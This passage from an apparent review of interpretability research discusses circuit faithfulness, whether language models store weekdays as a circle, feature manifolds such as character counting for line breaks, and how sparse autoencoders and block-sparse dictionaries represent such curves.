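Average faithfulness was misleading. When the full model barely prefers the correct verb, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score can take extreme values. The project therefore kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of them. The average for one circuit of around 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so the new average was also misleading.

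It is less clear why the error nodes matter. In the discussion below the report, a reader suggested that they might only keep activations within the range that later layers normally receive. One of the report's contributors thought this plausible but noted that inserting error terms from a prompt with the other verb form pushes the model towards that form. Errors that only kept activations in range should not have this effect, so they probably contain some information about the sentence. Testing the linear and nonlinear errors separately in the same way would help to show what kind of information.

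*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses transcoders, dictionaries that reproduce what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing a single activation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million latents, replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. All the test prompts were ones that the original got right without being very confident. Errors can compound because each layer's latents receive inputs that earlier errors have distorted.

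To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the exact error back at every layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and normalization fixed. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because the added error supplies whatever the latents miss. The error nodes in the resulting graph have no inputs, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them.

The replacement score is the share of influence, weighted by strength, that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer and 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with the same total number of latents. The remaining 63% and 39% pass through error nodes.

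Much of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3 because a cross-layer latent can influence distant layers directly, and a shorter path is less likely to pass through an error node. If every path had the average length, a score of 0.37 would mean that about 76% of influence avoided an error at each step, and a score of 0.61 about 81%. On the same assumption, shortening the paths alone would raise the score from 0.37 to about 0.54. The completeness score, which measures individual connections instead of whole paths, also rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80. Shorter paths make a circuit easier to read, but they are only weak evidence that the latents capture much more of the computation.

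More recent results also show that a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions by their average effect on the words a model is likely to produce. For a set of concepts, a sparse combination of these directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance in the vector that represented the concept. When the team swapped this component for that of another concept in a task where the model had to generate a category, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs 59% of the time. Swapping the rest of the vector, which held about 93% of the variance, had this effect only 5% of the time.

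Dictionaries can err in the opposite way, by using latents for variance that hardly affects the output. In a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues, a dictionary trained on reconstruction used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although changing that direction had no effect after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for that direction.

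The Gurnee result comes from proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. The experiment also did not test whether a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction keeps the small component that mattered, and a dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could have lost all of that component or none of it.

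## Are the days of the week stored as a circle?

Some of the error that dictionaries leave may come from features that need more than one direction. The toy model has no such features, but the day of the week could be one in a language model because it runs in a cycle. Several teams have found that the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order.

"Stored as a circle" can mean four things. The activations may form a circle. The circle may be a single feature rather than several. It may be continuous, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday also has a meaning. Or the model may compute with it, for example by moving three sevenths of the way around to add three days. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. The first claim is near the bottom of that scale and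 the last is near the top, so evidence for one of the four claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Features that need two dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tried to define when a feature really has more than one dimension. Joshua Engels also led the work on dark matter. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point, in a space of one or more dimensions, to each input on which the feature is active. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that its coordinates divide into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

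1. The groups are independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that a carries no information about b.
2. The feature is a mixture, p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b). Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, so b is exactly zero on a share w of the inputs, and the two parts do not overlap.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into a mixture of parts that are not active together. Latitude and longitude occur together but are roughly independent, so they count as two features. A dog-breed feature with one direction per breed is a mixture because only one breed is active at a time.

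A continuous circle passes this test. Let x = cos θ and y = sin θ, with every angle equally likely. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since the average of x²y² is 1/8 and independence would require ½ × ½ = ¼. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability.

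If the days are instead seven exact points on a circle, and all are equally common, a line through two of them holds two sevenths of the probability. The second condition, taken literally, then holds, and the heptagon is reducible. So whether the days form one irreducible feature depends partly on whether anything lies between the points.

Real activations are too noisy for yes-or-no conditions, so Engels and colleagues replaced those conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates (how much knowing one helps predict the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. They do not require the feature to be continuous, though continuity would lower the mixture index further.

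They also revised the superposition hypothesis. In the toy model, the activation is a sum of directions scaled by feature values. In their version it is

h = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a short list of numbers, the coordinates of one irreducible feature, and the columns of Vᵢ span a small subspace that belongs to that feature. Every direction in one subspace must be nearly perpendicular to every direction in another. Features are still sparse and the activation is still a plain sum, so the revision keeps most of the original picture. It is in fact the stricter hypothesis, because anyone can write a two-dimensional feature as two one-dimensional ones, while the revised version also requires that the terms cannot be broken down. There is still plenty of room: the number of subspaces that Engels and colleagues can guarantee grows exponentially with the dimension of the activation, although the exponent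 shrinks with the square of the features' own dimension.

### Finding the circles

Their search uses sparse autoencoders. A dictionary could cover a circle with two latents, but both would have to fire on every point. The sparsity penalty favours many latents with directions spread around the circle, because only some of them fire at once. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues could find the whole set by grouping the dictionary's latents by cosine similarity. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting points along their main directions of variation. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both almost exactly.

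In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups. Three groups formed circles in order: days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. The circles appear in the second and third main directions of variation. The first is a kind of intensity that changes the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They did not run the search on Llama 3 8B, where the circles showed up directly in the two main directions of variation among prompts about days and months.

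The circle is unlikely to be an artifact of which planes people chose to plot. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day in three models and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages, using all dimensions of the activation. For every ring they fitted, the shortest route followed the calendar, which is unlikely to be chance because there are 360 possible routes. It is well established that the days form a circle, but much less clear how many other concepts do. Engels and colleagues say they do not know why their search found so few.

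### One feature or seven?

The two scores give some support to the idea that each circle is a single feature. When Engels and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 1,000 groups by a combination of the scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. But they could not interpret some of the other high-scoring groups. The scores also describe only how the points are distributed, not whether the language model uses the plane as a unit.

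To test that, the team used a task that depends on the day or month, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting point and every interval up to one full cycle.

| | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

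GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task, so the team had no behaviour to intervene on and did not test whether the circles play a causal role. The two larger models do much better, but neither can answer the same questions written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

For these two models, the team fitted a plane in which the activation at each day's name falls at that day's place on a circle. It then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. This left the position in the plane as the only information about the day at that word and layer. In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

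Moving the activation within the dictionary's own plane, the one the search had found, also changed Mistral's answers. In layer 8, it shifted the balance between the old and new answers by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. In layer 6, the dictionary's plane still worked (2.32), but the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect. In another test, the team placed Mistral's activation at points across the plane, including inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

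So the plane contains enough information for the model to identify the day in the prompt, but this doesn't show that the plane holds a single feature. Seven one-dimensional features whose directions lie in a plane would give the same intervention results, and correlations between the features can arrange those directions in a circle. The case for a single feature would be stronger if the model used the space between the days.

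### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues found signs that the days of the week are stored as a circle. In Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. The word "weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave stronger evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the same seven answers. Distances between days along the first curve correlated with distances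 along the second at 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured distances between activations in a straight line.

When they then moved activations along the curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved activations in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the outputs strayed almost three times as far from those the model normally produces. They also ran the test backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, and these lay closer to the curve than to a straight line.

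The correlation compares only the distances between the seven days, so it will be high if both curves pass through the days in the same order at fairly even spacing, whether or not the points between the days mean anything. The smooth steering is better evidence, but it happens at layer 28, near the end of a 32-layer model, where a state halfway between two answers may only mean that the model gives some probability to each.

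Gupta and colleagues tested continuity directly. They fitted a ring in the same way but moved the activation at the day's name in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved it evenly around the ring, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother response. With the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, they again found steps when they moved the day's name in an early layer and a smooth change when they moved the answer in a late one. After an early intervention, the remaining layers can pull an in-between state towards one day or the other, whereas a late intervention passes almost directly into the output probabilities.

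They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. In Llama 3.1 8B, this sensitivity is low in seven regions, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier experiments had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so this pattern suggests that the model normally produces activations at the days but not on the arcs between them.

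How strong the pattern is depends on the direction of the change:

| Sensitivity between days, relative to sensitivity at days | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Changes in all directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The second row shows a modest effect in Llama and almost none in GPT-2 XL. Part of the pattern also comes from the output scores for the day names, although some of it remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those scores. They accept that nobody knows whether low sensitivity reliably marks normal activations. This result alone would be weak evidence.

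Their tests of meaning are more persuasive. If the ring represented time, each day would span about 51 degrees, and late evening should lie about 25 degrees from noon. The team gave Llama sentences that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. Earlier times did shift the activation towards the previous day and later times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the shift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

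The model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. Given the start of a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", it predicts an hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction that separates "late" from "early", which does not run along the ring, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

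The space between days might also represent uncertainty about the day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", making the odds more even moved the activation towards the centre of the ring along the line from one day, without rotating it towards the other day. For adjacent days, these lines were too close together to separate cleanly. The team read the activations at the full stop, which may not be the best place to look, because in its sample of web text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the day's name.

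Finally, the researchers looked for anything else that might occupy the arcs. They started with nearly 50,000 passages of web text ending in the name of a day and analysed about 33,000 of them. At first the arcs seemed full, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of each passage with each of the other six days and subtracted the seven versions' average activation from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven clusters. Most of the original scatter had come from differences between passages that shifted all seven days together. A rotation around the ring would have survived the subtraction, because it moves each day in a different direction.

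These passages all end in one of the seven day names, so the analysis could not have found "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had placed between Saturday and Sunday. This is a small gap, because a separate word with its own position adds an eighth point to the circle without making it continuous. Days are also discrete in ordinary language, and Gupta and colleagues say that a concept such as colour would be a fairer test of continuity in general. For the days of the week, the evidence now favours seven states in a circle over a continuous ring.

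This makes the circle of days more like the toy model than it first seemed. If the direction encodes which day it is and the distance from the centre reflects how strongly the text indicates that day, then the ring looks much like seven one-dimensional features that share a plane. The toy model stored five features as a pentagon in the same way. But nothing in the toy model favoured a particular order, so the calendar order still needs an explanation.

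### Does the model add by going around the circle?

Small networks trained only on modular addition compute with circles. Since Mistral and Llama have circles for days and months, a natural guess was that they add four months by turning a third of the way around. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. When they removed everything in the late activations that depended on the starting day alone or the interval alone, a clear circle for the answer remained.

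In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February.

The pattern of errors was one clue. If the model used a circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. With intervals of up to two years, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of the time when it did not. Some of that gap reflects larger numbers, but even when the month's number and the interval added up to between 13 and 24, accuracy was only 68%. This clue is not very dependable, because Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, missed only one of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked, 78 of which cross the end of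 the year. Differences in the wording, the model or the scoring method may explain the conflicting results.

The interventions are better evidence. Feucht and colleagues found a small subspace at the end of the prompt that carries the result from layer 18 onwards, and copied its contents from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Overall, copying sums into questions about months worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right. When they instead copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60% of the time, and the intervention never made it more likely to name a month.

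A calculation on the circle of months could not produce this result, because 3 and 15 are both March on that circle, and the model still distinguishes them after layer 18. The model often has the right sum even when it gives the wrong month. For questions it had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, copying the contents into an addition problem revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model also could not have used the circle of answers for this step, because probes did not reliably find that circle at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

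The model does use circles to add, but they are circles for numbers. It represents a sum n by the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

for periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, for instance, and the one with period 2 says whether the sum is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained on plain addition, and could then use them to change the model's answers about days, months and hours. They had to push ten times harder than the natural size of the signal, so other parts of the activation probably matter as well.

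Accuracy on these tasks depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, on months from 81% to 37%, and on days from 92% to 41%. The month and day problems used intervals of up to one cycle. When all the other neurons in the layer were set to zero instead, accuracy on addition was 86%.

The results are messiest for days of the week. The sums came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. Another experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, although the same neurons are clearly involved.

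These results are consistent with the earlier interventions. Moving August to October on the circle changes the answer because later layers get the month from the circle and can then convert it into a number. The model therefore uses the circle, but it does not add by rotating it. This has been shown in only one model. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards or examine how 14 becomes February, a step that may involve the late circle. Nobody has traced the same calculation in Mistral, the model that the rotation idea first came from.

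## Are some quantities stored on curves, and what do dictionaries make of them?

The days of the week look like seven separate states on a circle, but years, temperatures and lengths can take a great many ordered values. Giving each value its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, and putting them all along a single direction would leave neighbouring values hard to tell apart. Language models seem to place the values along a curve, which is a compromise between the two. Such a curve, or a surface for something like geographic position, is a feature manifold, whose points represent the values of one feature. "Manifold" has a strict definition in mathematics, but Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use it for any curved, low-dimensional structure that activations seem to lie on, and admit that they do so partly out of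 convention and partly out of hope.

### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. The years of a century form a line segment, the dates of a year form a circle, and an on-or-off feature has one value. As in the toy model, the activation is a sum over the features present, but each feature contributes a strength multiplied by a unit vector v(z) that depends on the feature's value z.

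They make two hypotheses. The first is that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously, so a segment becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, though either may be stretched and bent. The second is that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them, and falls as d grows:

cos(v(z), v(z′)) = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0.

For small d, the right-hand side is about 1 + g′(0)d². Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so v(z) and v(z′) are about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. The factor √(−2g′(0)) is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many short steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the concept's values. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points need not be proportional to the distance between their values.

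To test this, the team used GPT-2 small's activations for the years of the twentieth century, which a dictionary had isolated. The years came in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were more spread out than earlier ones. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the scale log(2019 − year), which the team chose because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

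The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed. Any curve can be matched exactly to a line segment if the scale is chosen after the curve is measured, so the theory makes a prediction only if the distance is fixed beforehand. The logarithmic scale does, however, leave little room for adjustment. Dates of the year are a cleaner case because the team had proposed ordinary calendar distance at the start, and it had a correlation of 0.97 with distance along the loop. But those vectors came from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and the fit required reducing them to a few dimensions. Colours fitted less well.

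Modell and colleagues also suggest why the curves bend. The next layer mostly applies linear maps to an activation. If the years lay on a straight line, a linear map could only extract a quantity that rises or falls steadily with the year. When the curve bends through more dimensions, a linear map can also extract something like whether the year is in the 1960s.

### Counting characters in a line

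*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a feature manifold in a language model. Much text on the internet has lines of limited width, and a model trained on it learns to predict where the lines break. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42 so far, ending in "also called". The word "tin" would still fit, but if the next word is "aluminum", the model should predict a line break first. The model receives tokens with no character counts attached, so it has to work out the position in the line, the line's width and the length of the next word. When the team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks well by the third line.

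When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can predict the count from an early activation with an R² of 0.985, which makes it look as if the count were stored along one direction. Removing the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions badly only where the next token was a line break. Replacing their contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

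The curve also ripples. As two counts get further apart, their vectors go from similar to partly opposite, then become slightly similar again. The team got the same pattern by taking vectors in 150 dimensions that resembled only their neighbours and compressing them into five. The ripples are therefore a form of interference, as in the toy model, but between values of one feature rather than between different features. The team also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

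The model builds and uses the curve in several steps:

1. **Counting.** Several attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, assume about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.
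2. **Comparing.** The token for the previous line break carries the line's width, on a similar curve. An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products of transformed activations. Some heads transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes them attend to the line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.
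3. **Deciding.** Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at telling whether a line break came next, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The second step suggested a way to cause an error. Some of the heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, while most of the other 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The explanation predicted an error nobody had been looking for, which is stronger evidence for it than another good fit would have been.

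Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model gets a single line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token. Attempts to repeat parts of the study on open models are at an early stage. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reports some disagreement with the original, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

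### Ten latents for one curve

The team found the curve through a dictionary of 10 million latents. Ten of them responded to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. Usually two or three fired at once. Mixing neighbouring latents in different proportions gives the points in between, so the ten reconstruct the curve for all 150 counts with only slight kinks.

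This is a success for the dictionary. The researchers had first tried to work without one and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know to look for line width and character count separately. But each latent on its own looks like a detector for "roughly the middle of the line", and a circuit drawn with such latents has many connections where one drawn with the curve needs a single transformation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

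### When a curve takes latents from rarer features

Ten latents out of 10 million is a small price, but a wider dictionary might keep adding latents to the same curve. Michaud and colleagues, whose simple model of rare features came up in connection with dark matter, worked out what would happen then. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features,

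Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢnᵢ = N,

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss on that feature. An on-or-off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold can gain from many. When the team trained dictionaries on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly through dozens of latents.

Suppose that frequencies fall as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and that the loss on every feature falls as L(n) ∝ n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent would help every feature equally, so pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for all of them. This gives

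nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

If β < α, then γ is greater than 1, and the few most common features take a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets. The number of features that receive any latent at all is

D(N) ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α)),

which grows more slowly than N. If β > α, D grows in proportion to N and there is no problem. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary 100 times as wide finds only about 25 times as many features.

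One manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold. When the manifold has n latents and the dictionary has found D features, another latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β), while a latent for the next undiscovered feature reduces it by D^−1.5. If β is 0.05, these reductions are equal when n is about 97 million and D is about 2.9 million, which explains the split in the simulation.

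Michaud and colleagues say they do not know whether real dictionaries are in this regime, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. Frequency fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a slip, because their own formula gives a slope of −(1+α), which would make α negative and put the dictionaries outside this regime. Latent frequencies are an unreliable guide in any case, because absorption and splitting distort them. Another rough estimate, from how language models improve with size, gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34. At the low end the exponent would be 0.98, and manifolds would do a dictionary very little harm.

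Their best evidence against the problem comes from more realistic manifolds. Points on a hollow sphere are all equally far from the centre, but a real feature can vary in strength. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle whose radius varies. When the team let the sphere's radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The dictionary had learned a set of axes instead of cutting the surface into ever smaller pieces.

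The idea that dictionaries crowd latents onto manifolds is sound in principle, but so far there is little sign of it in language models. If it were happening, many latents would have a near-identical neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope dictionaries, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, the neighbours were latents that never fire. The counting study is also reassuring, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. There was some splitting, with three latents that covered the same range of counts but responded most strongly to different line widths. However, that study covers one curve in one model, and Michaud and colleagues are unsure how ripples would affect their own result.

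### Captured, shattered or diluted

Even if manifolds do not take many latents, a dictionary may still represent them in a form that is hard to use. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Which latents fire | Can a small fixed group rebuild the whole manifold? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few at every point | Yes |
| Shattering | Almost entirely different ones in different regions | No |
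| Dilution | Many, in overlapping sets | No |

They prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold when it contains k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, reconstruction is good, and no two of the dictionary's directions have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For the six-dimensional character count, that limit is 1/11. Latents that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve have much higher cosine similarities, so the theorem has little relevance to the dictionaries people actually train. It also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing latents, not a trained encoder.

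On synthetic data, dictionaries captured manifolds best when about four latents could fire at once. Allowing too few fragmented the manifolds, and allowing too many diluted them. So whether a manifold looks whole or fragmented can depend on a setting the researcher chose.

The team then trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which the team classifies as dilution. Some extra latents are unavoidable because latents cannot be negative. Two latents cover only a wedge of a plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. But there were more extra latents than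 this would explain.

Most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these as fragments of a single curve, but they could also be features in their own right. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents sums partly through a circle with a period of ten. If it stores years in a similar way, a latent for the last digit describes something real. The reconstruction test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it is based on the assumption that the years form one manifold.

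Bhalla and colleagues try to regroup a manifold's scattered latents after training, using a version of the Ising model of magnets. Each latent is either on or off, and each pair has a link, a number that is positive if the two fire together more than expected from the other latents and negative if they exclude each other. Links should be positive between latents that jointly capture a manifold and negative between latents that divide it up, so strong links of either sign put latents in the same group. On nine latents from three known manifolds (colours, days and temperatures), this method recovered the right groups, while similarity of direction did not. Engels and colleagues had searched for circles by similarity of direction, so they may have missed some.

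The method also found a group that no one was looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But a test on nine latents is small, and the team calls regrouping a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

The more direct remedy is to make a subspace the basic unit of the dictionary. Several teams have built dictionaries whose latents come in blocks, each with a few directions. The encoder calculates how strongly each block responds as a whole, keeps the strongest few and sets the rest to zero. All coordinates within an active block can vary freely, so the sparsity constrains which features are present but not where each one lies on its manifold. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *Structuring Sparsity* that this is the right form of sparsity if activations are sparse sums of points from low-dimensional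 subspaces.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a reason to expect a large benefit from blocks of directions when a feature fills a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. If such a feature has d dimensions and only k < d latents may fire for it, the number of latents needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With d = 6 and k = 1, halving the error takes about 32 times as many latents, whereas a block of six directions has no error. The character count does not meet the proof's condition, because it is a thin curve in six dimensions. For a curve, halving the error takes only about twice as many single-direction latents, which may be why ten were enough.

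The same work trained a dictionary of 4,096 blocks, each with six directions, on GPT-2, and compared it with three ordinary types that had the same number of directions:

| | Best ordinary dictionary | Blocks of six |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Naming the member of a family, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Prediction quality kept by the language model | 99.7% | 98.7% |
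| Accuracy of descriptions in words | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The drop in absorption is large. The second row is less fair to ordinary dictionaries, because the researchers chose up to six latents for how well they detect the whole family, and a latent that fires on every weekday need not distinguish Monday from Tuesday. In the third row, the loss of prediction quality rises from 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. A block can also hold more than one feature. One block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

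In synthetic tests, Fel and colleagues found that blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of known manifolds, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK dictionary. Their results on real networks come from image models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a harder synthetic test, with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, in which blocks recovered 77% of the variance, compared with 36% for an ordinary dictionary. But some manifolds split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually captured nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold, and after that nothing in training favored merging them.

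Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this splitting by making blocks with overlapping directions compete, so that only one can fire on a given input. This raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. Block size remained a problem. All their blocks had three dimensions, and some absorbed up to three unrelated straight features. When they mixed block sizes, training failed to match blocks to features under any selection rule they tried. Anyone who uses blocks therefore has to guess both their size and their number, and can still get splitting and merging.

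*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) avoids these guesses by using labelled examples. Its method searches for functions of a known quantity that a linear map can read from the activations, then finds the directions that encode them. In Llama 2 7B, the method was applied to the release dates of almost 30,000 songs, films and books. It found a curve on which the decades are roughly separable, and moving activations along the curve changed the years that the model gave. The method assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the text. This is probably untrue of release dates, which are related to artist and genre, so the curve may include some information about those too. The method also works only for quantities that someone has labelled.

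## Did the toy model fail, or the dictionaries built on it?

A failed prediction rarely shows which assumption was wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury strayed from the orbits they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the known planets. Uranus was being pulled by a planet they had not yet discovered, Neptune. They looked for another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but there was none, and Newton's law turned out to be slightly wrong. An observation tests a hypothesis only together with the other assumptions used to make the prediction, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem.

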